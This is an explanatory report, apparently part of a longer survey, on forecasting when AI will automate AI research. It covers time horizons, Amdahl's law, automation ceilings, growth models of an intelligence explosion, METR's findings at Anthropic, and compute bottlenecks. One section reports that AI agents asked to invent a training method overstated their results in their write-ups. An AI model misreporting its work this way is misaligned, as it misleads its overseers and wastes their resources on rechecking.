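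OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers delegated only monitoring tasks and code for running models, at the success rates above, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 40% would lift the average from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the AI. A shift towards harder tasks would hide real progress. OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May, and the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

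OpenAI's data can also show fast or slow progress, depending on the success level a forecaster chooses. The following figures come from a rough calculation that treats the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws a logistic success curve through each month's two points.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
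| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' horizon on real research work has grown nearly as fast as METR's trend at 50% success, but has hardly changed at 80%. Agents improved a lot on long tasks and only a little on short ones, which made the success curve flatter. This pattern would tend to appear if agents fail some tasks regardless of length, either because they lack a skill or because the instructions are unclear. So would a change in which short tasks researchers delegate. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

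### Naam's case against the forecasts

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. Agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam doesn't accuse the forecasters of bad faith, since nobody had such data when they built their models.

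The gap is less damaging than its size suggests, for reasons Naam partly accepts. METR defines a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer with little or no background two hours, so someone who already knows the project may need far less time. Naam reports that METR put the difference at up to tenfold. METR also expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes any fixed gap in a predictable time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap delays the forecast by 18 months and a hundredfold gap by two years.

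Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing slowly. METR's doubling time is robust to errors in the human task times, but ErnestScribbler checked this only on METR's own tasks, so the result doesn't show that AI improves at the same speed on real work. The rough calculation above supports Naam at 80% success but supports him much less at 50%, where the doubling time on real work was about five months.

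The success rate that matters depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can spot failures quickly may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, and in an OpenAI poll 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. An agent that works for weeks without supervision needs a much higher success rate on each step. The 80% horizon is a better guide for that kind of work, and forecasts depend heavily on how fast it grows. Going from 16 minutes to one working month takes 9.3 doublings, which is under three years at METR's pace and more than 14 years at the 19-month pace in the table.

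## Whether automation can reach the last tasks

If agents fail some research tasks whatever their length, people have to do those tasks, and the time this takes limits how much AI can speed up the whole job. A forecast that uses the automation fraction needs an assumption about where that fraction levels off. That level is 105% for coding in the AI Futures Model and 100% in Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR. The difference barely changes the date when AI does most of the work, but only the 105% level gives a date when AI does all of it.

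### Amdahl's law

The limit that leftover human work sets on a speed-up is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work, s times as fast as people did. The rest takes as long as before, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI does a fraction f of a job s times as fast as people, the speedup of the whole job can't exceed 1/(1−f), however large s becomes. Forecasters assume this maximum speedup when AI works almost instantly. If AI does 95% of a job ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes only 6.9 times as fast, against a limit of 20. Raising f from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases the limit by 2%.

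Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* names full automation as the weakest part of his argument that AI could dramatically accelerate science. The argument works if AI can do everything that scientific progress requires, but AI might manage only 99% of it. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the work still allows a speed-up of up to 100 times, so how much the remaining 1% matters depends on how large an acceleration the forecaster has in mind.

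### Three ceilings on one curve

Let A be the level at which the automation fraction levels off. The fraction then follows

$$f=\frac{A}{1+(E_{\text{mid}}/E)^{v}}$$

where E is effective compute and v the speed of automation, as in Kwa's formula, and E_mid is the level at which f is half of A. Writing x for (E/E_mid)^v, the largest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}=\frac{1+x}{1+(1-A)\,x}$$

With A at 0.95, this expression approaches 20 as x grows but never passes it. With A at 1, it equals 1 + x and grows without limit, but people always have some work left to do. With A at 1.05, the denominator reaches zero when x is 20, so AI does all the work once effective compute reaches E_mid × 20^(1/v).

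The next table is an illustration that takes 1/v as 2.85, the middle of the range Kwa considers plausible.

| Effective compute, as a multiple of E_mid | Speed-up limit, A = 0.95 | A = 1 | A = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9x | 2x | 2.1x |
| 50 | 4.2x | 5x | 6.2x |
| 700 | 7.3x | 11x | 22x |
| 5,100 | 10.5x | 21x | AI does everything |
| 490,000 | 17x | 100x | AI does everything |
| 350 million | 19.6x | 1,000x | AI does everything |

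In the first row, where AI does about half the work, the three limits are within about 10% of one another. Estimates of present-day uplift are far less precise than that, so they can't show which ceiling is right.

To turn this into dates, suppose that AI did a third of the work in AI research in January 2026 and that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, Kwa's estimate of the pace at that time. Suppose also that this growth rate stays constant because automation doesn't speed it up.

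| Share of the work AI does | A = 0.95 | A = 1 | A = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 95% | never | 4.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 99% | never | 5.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 99.9% | never | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 100% | never | never | 4.2 years |

Lowering the ceiling from 105% to 100% delays 90% automation by about four months, 95% by about eight months, and 99% by almost two years. If a forecaster's milestone is a tenfold speed-up in research, it requires only 90% automation, which all three curves reach within 13 months of each other.

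The 100% curve never reaches milestones that require AI to do every task, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. It never reaches the Automated Coder either. If people must do even 0.1% of the coding and nothing can substitute for it, a company that lost its programmers would finish nothing, while one that lost its AI would go back to its old speed. The company would therefore rather keep its programmers than its AI, even though the AI makes them a thousand times as fast.

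### 100% or 105%

The AI Futures Project argues for a ceiling above 100% because a curve that levels off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that humans do better than AI. It considers this unrealistic, since it expects AI to eventually be able to do all of them. Kwa deliberately chose a conservative ceiling of 100% to test whether forecasts of extremely powerful AI still hold without complete automation.

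People already do every one of these tasks, which is a fair reason to expect that some AI could, and so to set A above 100%. But it gives no reason to choose 105% over 101%, so Kwa was right to call the figure somewhat arbitrary. Under the assumptions of the last table, AI finishes the last task after 3.5 years if A is 110%, 4.2 years if it is 105%, 5.9 years if it is 101% and 8.4 years if it is 100.1%. Each time the excess over 100% shrinks tenfold, the date comes about two and a half years later. Nobody can observe that excess, which stands in for how much harder the hardest coding tasks are than typical ones.

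The effect of this choice on the AI Futures Model depends on the anchor. The time horizon and revenue anchors directly set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, so the shape of the automation curve mainly affects how much AI helps along the way. With the uplift anchor, the modellers read the requirement off the curve, so the curve's assumed top directly affects the forecast date. The team now gives uplift the most weight, so the assumed top of 105% probably matters more than it did when Kwa criticised it.

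The two sides are also closer than the figures suggest. In the discussion under METR's note, Kwa treated 95% automation of AI research in his model as roughly equivalent to 100% automation of coding in the other side's. The algebra supports this, since a curve with a 100% ceiling is at 95.2% when a curve with the same midpoint and slope but a 105% ceiling reaches 100%.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

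Kwa built his model in about 15 hours, as a simpler check on the AI Futures Model. One equation is the logistic curve above, with A at 1. The other gives the growth of S, the efficiency of AI software:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and effective compute is C times S. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so as the automated fraction f rises, each remaining task gets more people, L/(1−f), which is a form of Amdahl's law applied to labour. The exponent α accounts for diminishing returns to adding people, ζ does the same for compute, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

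METR's note describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses", which Kwa took from other models and from asking around.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research input, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
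| Combined returns to labour and compute, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from these ranges. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032, though the note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

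The sensitivity analysis fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. Slow automation and a high β delayed the date most. With β at 0.9, the median moves to 2034. It moves into 2036 with 1/v above 3.6, which means that software must become more than about 37 times as efficient for automation to rise from 50% to 73%. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high β, but his range for 1/v runs up to 4.2, so slow automation alone could be enough.

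The other parameters mattered little. Labour's share of research input had little effect, even though AI replaces labour, because labour and compute both grow very fast in this model.

The equations also imply that progress in this model keeps its pace only if compute or staff keep growing. Once AI does most of the work, 1/(1−f) grows roughly in proportion to (CS)^v, so better software feeds back into research with an exponent of αv. Within Kwa's ranges that exponent is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the extra automation makes it easier. With a 105% ceiling in the same equations, 1/(1−f) becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The AI Futures Model avoids an instant explosion in the rate of progress at that point partly because research still has to wait for experiments, which use compute.

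The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model give similar dates. At median settings, the AI Futures Model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. Kwa's model puts 99% automation in 2032 without assuming full automation, superexponential time horizons or any substitution between tasks. The comparison is loose because the first milestone covers coding and the second covers all of AI research. Kwa's model also lets extra compute make up for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which brings its date forward.

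A member of the AI Futures team replied that the model looked "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. He wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought this was probably impossible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025 that there is almost no automation to fit the model to.

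Another reader added stricter bottlenecks to the model, which moved the date back by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered much more. Kwa agreed that the shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

On a logistic curve, cutting the work left to people from 1% to 0.1% takes the same increase in effective compute as cutting it from 10% to 1%. That increase is between about 30-fold and 16,000-fold, depending on where v falls in Kwa's range. If the final 1% is a different kind of work, and not just a harder version of what AI already does, the curve could flatten early, which would make the 2032 date too soon.

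### How strict the bottleneck is

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for the missing human work. In practice, a research team with unlimited free code might run more and cruder experiments, and so need less careful thought about each one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as a main determinant of how much AI can accelerate a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

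Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε here, which is zero when two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If AI does its share instantly and people must do the remaining share r, the limit on the speed-up is

$$r^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)}\qquad(\varepsilon<1)$$

If people must still do 5% of research work, the maximum speedup depends on how easily automated work can substitute for theirs, measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε. When ε is zero, the limit is Amdahl's 1/r, where r is the share of work left to people, which gives 20x. The limit rises to about 90x at an elasticity of one-third, the AI Futures Model's setting for coding tasks, and to 400x at one-half. At an elasticity of one or more, there is no limit.

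In July, Kwa (2026) used data from Anthropic to test the strict version, in which coding and other research work must go together in fixed proportions. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding, then even instant coding would let them at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise is therefore impossible on the strict assumption. Kwa thought it implausible that AI made each hour of coding more than 23 times as productive, or that staff spent less than 17% of their time coding. Based on those two judgements, he estimated the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 or higher.

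The argument is weakest in its step from lines of code to useful code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing eight by the central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4, still more than double. But if half of the remaining code also had little value, the figure falls to about 2.2, close to what strict bottlenecks allow. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

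This result may also fail to predict the last tasks, because an elasticity that holds when AI writes the code and people do the other half of the job may not hold when people do only 5%. By then, teams will have found ways around the tasks that are easy to avoid, and the remaining tasks are likely to have no substitute.

### What might be left

Within AI research, the tasks most likely to remain unautomated are those whose results are slow or expensive to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes rapid gains on very large software projects that a computer can check easily and that need little original thinking. Its author expected AI to be able to do such tasks by the end of 2026, even when they would take people years or decades, but put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. The gap between the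 two forecasts roughly indicates how much of AI research the author thinks consists of other kinds of work. Anthropic reported in April that its speed-up from AI was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", and METR's tests in November also found AI weaker on judgement.

AI may also be able to automate judgement. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. The test used tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show how AI would do on questions that take a year to settle. In a discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay critical of the AI 2027 scenario, one of the scenario's forecasters replied that he expected automation to be less uneven than the critic did, partly because he thought research taste carries over between domains. If he is right, AI may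 not need to learn a long tail of separate skills one by one.

Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures modellers, suggests that the last work left to people could instead be what he calls "epistemics and alignment". An AI might have the technical skill to do all the coding, while the company using it still needs people to check that it reports its results honestly and does what the company meant. Halstead notes that these problems have already held uplift down, so the measured trend should include their effect so far. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and nothing can substitute for them, they would become the main constraint and the uplift trend would slow.

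The wider economy contains more kinds of work, and so more tasks that automation might not reach. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on text-based tasks from their jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality. If people had to redo every failed task but could spot failures without effort, the speed-up would be at most about 8x at 88% success and 33x at 97%.

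Economists tend to be more pessimistic about such gaps. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to a summary from Princeton (2026), but find that it also creates bottlenecks in the remaining tasks. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their results show output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Kwa thought the main disagreement with them was whether AI research is much easier to automate than the general economy. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* assumes instead that any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation, and gets growth of 2 to 20 times the historical 3% a year, even though bottlenecks hold it back along the way.

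A task can also stay human without slowing other work. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives dementia care and sport as possible examples, and expects growth after 2030 to be limited mostly by things like energy. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI also allows some tasks to stay human, because one way AI can meet it is by doing work that earns more than half of all wages. On the illustrative curves above, AI passes 50% within a month of the same date whether the ceiling is 95%, 100% or 105%.

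## Whether AI research speeds up or runs into diminishing returns

Automating more of AI research increases the effort put into it, but progress may not speed up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if better AI increases research effort faster than the work needed for further gains grows.

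### The feedback equation

Most models of this contest, including Kwa's, use a form of an equation that the economist Chad Jones applied to innovation in general in 1995. Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability, and let R be the research input. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work. As in Kwa's model, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

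$$g=\frac{R^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

If the research input R stays fixed and β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency S takes about 50% longer than the one before. To keep the growth rate constant, R has to grow by β/λ per cent for every 1% that S grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from farming to semiconductors have likewise needed ever more research to keep up steady progress. Studies of past software and AI algorithms have also found that efficiency gains don't speed up further gains unless some other feedback helps.

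AI could supply that feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the case in which AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate becomes

$$g=c\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In this equation, even complete automation does so only when λ exceeds β. The condition is easier to meet if better software also makes each AI researcher more skilled, because research input then grows faster than S.

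### Where a limit on software enters

The equation lets S grow forever, but any given task must need some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a limit and estimate that software will still be 6 to 16 factors of ten less efficient than that limit when AI can do all AI research. Their main reference point is the human brain, which shows that one system can learn a great deal with modest computation. To estimate how far software could go beyond the brain, they asked various people to guess the possible gains and had others review the answers. They call these estimates especially speculative, and Davidson has since accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations.

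The next table combines their range with the growth equation as an illustration. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives as the recent pace from better training software alone. It also assumes that growth continues at full speed until it hits the limit.

| λ − β | Thousandfold gain | Near limit (10⁶) | Far limit (10¹⁶) |
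|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (accelerating) | 26 months | 33 months | 35 months |
| 0 (steady) | 45 months | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 (fading) | 7.5 years | 37 years | 4,000 years |

When growth accelerates, the distance to the limit barely affects when software reaches it. The far limit is ten billion times higher than the near one, but software reaches it only two months later. The distance does determine how capable AI is when the acceleration ends. When growth fades, the limit hardly matters, because software takes decades or millennia to come near it. A change of 0.2 in λ − β, well within the uncertainty about either exponent, shifts the date of the thousandfold gain by between a year and a half and almost four years.

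All these times are proportional to how long the first doubling takes, and estimates of that differ too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the original GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Starting from that pace would double every entry in the table.

A limit could also slow progress long before software reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's work, growth accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over the factors of ten remaining before the limit, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. Acceleration then ends after one factor of ten if the limit is six factors of ten away, and after 2.7 if it is 16 away. In the logistic formula, by contrast, a ceiling has almost no effect until growth is close to it. Forecasters who agree on the limit can therefore disagree about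 how long acceleration lasts, depending on whether they expect ideas to become scarce gradually or suddenly.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) considers feedback loops in which AI helps design better chips or build more of them, as well as improving software. The two chip loops could continue after software reached its limit, but they would probably be slower because they depend on factories.

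### What a capability ceiling does to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into two steps. Let a be the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, and b the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by 1%. Progress then accelerates without any growth in other inputs when

$$a\,b>\beta$$

As AI nears a capability ceiling, further efficiency gains make it cheaper but hardly more capable, so a falls towards zero. Acceleration therefore stops while capability is still rising. Bottlenecks affect b, because better AI speeds up research less if people still have to do some of the tasks, or if the company runs short of compute for experiments or for running its AI researchers. Shortages of data or training compute can also hold back capability itself. Because a and b can both change, the condition might hold for a few years and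 then fail.

The paper roughly estimates where AI stands now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The researchers calculated from the uplift engineers report that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for reasoning models, 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity each year, while the threshold requires a sevenfold rise. By this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

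The estimate relies on self-reported uplift, and the paper warns that the return appears to be rising. Two of its authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a METR (2026) research note that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They listed several bottlenecks that might end such an acceleration early, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

They also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI might become much better at the optimisation problems involved in improving AI, and speed up that work, while improving slowly at other economically valuable tasks. A forecaster could then be right that AI research will accelerate and still predict transformative AI too early.

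### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI research has sped up comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff, including Cunningham and Whitfill, worked with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, staff surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

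METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. After also considering the other evidence, METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

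METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, it guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one, so on this guess AI alone would raise it to about 1.7 times. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

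The growth equation gives one reason to take the result seriously. Suppose AI had boosted research once and its contribution had then stayed constant, while people and chips kept growing as before. With β at 0.6 and an old doubling time of 4.5 months, a jump to 1.9 times the old pace would fade to about 1.4 times after five months and 1.2 times after a year, as ideas became harder to find. If the index tracks software efficiency, averaging 1.9 times the old pace over a whole year means that AI's contribution kept growing. METR also concluded that it had grown. This is still some way from a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing too.

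In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Some of the difference between 12 and 1.9 is probably exaggeration, and the rest is what bottlenecks and diminishing returns would produce.

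Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The benchmark figure is public, but readers have to trust METR for the 80% and for its tentative finding that no major bottleneck was in sight for the next 12 months. METR's own access was also incomplete, because Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and the interviews excluded some topics. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence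 were unsure how to fit it together.

METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons the estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because something other than AI may have helped Anthropic, the index focuses on checkable tasks, and the comparison period may have been slow. If the normal earlier pace was 20% faster, for instance, the estimate would fall to 1.6. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and Anthropic was still automating more of its research.

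METR initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. Wishful interpretation is less likely because the result went against its staff's expectations. The pace had risen even at the bottom of the 1.5 to 2.8 interval, so Anthropic is no longer plausibly in the fading case. But a single year's average can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

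### Whether experiments need too much compute

The strongest argument against a speedup is that scarce compute will hold automated research back, as Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues. Researchers can't know whether an idea for training AI better works until they test it, and tests take chips. A company that could suddenly run a million AI researchers would have far more ideas to try but no more compute to try them on.

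Adding experiments to the growth equation shows how much this matters. Let X be the compute available for experiments and θ the weight of researchers' work in the research input:

$$R=N^{\theta}X^{1-\theta}$$

Here N is the number of AI researchers, which grows in proportion to S. If the stock of chips is fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(θλ − β). The next table illustrates this with λ = 1, β = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

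| Weight of researchers' work, θ | Exponent | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments cost nothing) | +0.4 | 17 months |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 5 years |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 11 years |
| 0 (only experiments count) | −0.6 | 45 years |

Acceleration requires θ above 0.6 here. In the ranges Thomas Kwa used for METR, the exponent on labour is at most 0.35 and β is at least 0.3. In these ranges, with a fixed stock of chips, even fully automated research would accelerate only if the exponent were near 0.35 and β near 0.3. If AI researchers' work can't replace experiments at all, the last row applies once researchers are plentiful.

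When research depends on chips, software progress can continue, but its pace depends on how fast the chip supply grows. In the row where θ is 0.3, a company whose total compute grew 1% would eventually gain about 3.3% in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that past improvements in algorithms came while compute was growing, and that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit compute growth.

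Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which weakens Erdil's argument. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in inverse proportion to S, X would grow as fast as N and the bottleneck would disappear from the equation. This does happen for small experiments, but it may not for experiments at the scale of the largest models, because companies tend to use the savings to train larger models. So the dispute partly depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

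METR's assessment doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic's compute was still growing when METR studied the company. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would greatly slow Anthropic within a year. The acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, but research might not have sped up if compute had stood still. Erdil's argument is strongest for the period after about 2030, if growth in chips slows then.

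In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He made these forecasts after METR had published its findings, so someone who takes the compute argument seriously can accept that research is speeding up and still expect a long wait.

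Patel expects a much faster change, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks that AI research, like mathematics, has many neglected opportunities that persistence would uncover. The comparison is good for the parts of AI research that consist of reasoning or writing code. It is weaker for the rest, because checking a proof takes very little compute, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips.

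### Rising costs

Others emphasise the cost of each improvement. Naam argued in September, before METR's assessment, that there was no sign of acceleration yet and that each gain would take exponentially more compute and money. METR's figures have since shown signs of acceleration, though Naam's figures still show slower gains on OpenAI's real tasks than on benchmarks. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

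That finding means β is above zero, which the models of acceleration also assume. It makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't exclude one, since the outcome depends on whether the feedback from AI outweighs β. Rising costs are also hard to interpret while companies spend more every year, because progress gets more expensive both when returns diminish and when companies choose to pay more for faster progress. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this breakdown.

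### Asking AI to invent a training method

AI could also speed up research less than these equations suggest if it can't yet come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it, and each could use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

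OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully matched the human method. They already knew about the method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

The published method was hard to match, because it had succeeded where many other attempts at new methods presumably failed. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The 15% is also weak evidence of what AI would achieve on other problems, since it comes from a single method. Still, the agents had chips and could run experiments, so their shortfall was not simply due to a lack of compute. The result is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up researchers who choose the direction themselves.

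The overstated write-ups also affect the growth equation. If AI researchers often report gains that aren't real, people or other AIs have to rerun the experiments, which uses up the compute that Erdil considers scarce. A company could then run many more AI researchers and get much less than a proportional increase in useful research.

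## How forecasters weigh ceilings against rates

Anyone who publishes a forecast has to combine doubts about the rate of progress with doubts about the ceiling. Ajeya Cotra did this in her biological anchors by setting aside 10% for the chance that no amount of compute would be enough, and the same arithmetic works for any ceiling. Let p be the chance that a ceiling blocks the milestone, and let F(t) be the chance that AI reaches it by time t if nothing blocks it. The forecast is then

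$$P(t)=(1-p)\,F(t)$$

The published median is the date at which P(t) reaches 50%, which requires F to reach 0.5/(1−p). That is the 62.5th percentile of F if p is 20%, and the 83rd if p is 40%. If p is 50% or more, the forecast has no median, because F can't exceed 100%. Similarly, it has no 90th percentile if p is 10% or more.

The next table shows illustrative waiting times in years, assuming that without a ceiling the median wait is four years, the 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 11 years, and the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

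| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.4 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 5% chance of a blocking ceiling | 1.5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 9% chance | 1.5 | 4.4 | 25 |
| 20% chance | 1.6 | 5.2 | never |
| 40% chance | 1.8 | 8.7 | never |
| 50% chance | 2.0 | never | never |
| No ceiling, growth 25% slower | 1.9 | 5.3 | 15 |

Slower growth stretches every wait by the same factor, here a third. A 9% chance of a ceiling delays the median by only five months but more than doubles the wait to the 90th percentile. A forecaster's doubts about the ceiling therefore show up mostly in the late tail, until p gets large. The median's sensitivity to p is

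$$\frac{dt}{dp}=\frac{F(t)}{(1-p)\,f(t)}$$

where f is the density of F, the chance of arrival per year around that date. In the example, each extra percentage point of p delays the median by about half a month when p is near zero, one month when it is 20%, and four to five months when it is 40%. The median is also very sensitive when f is small, as it is for a forecaster who expects the milestone either soon or much later.

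### Lifland's long tail

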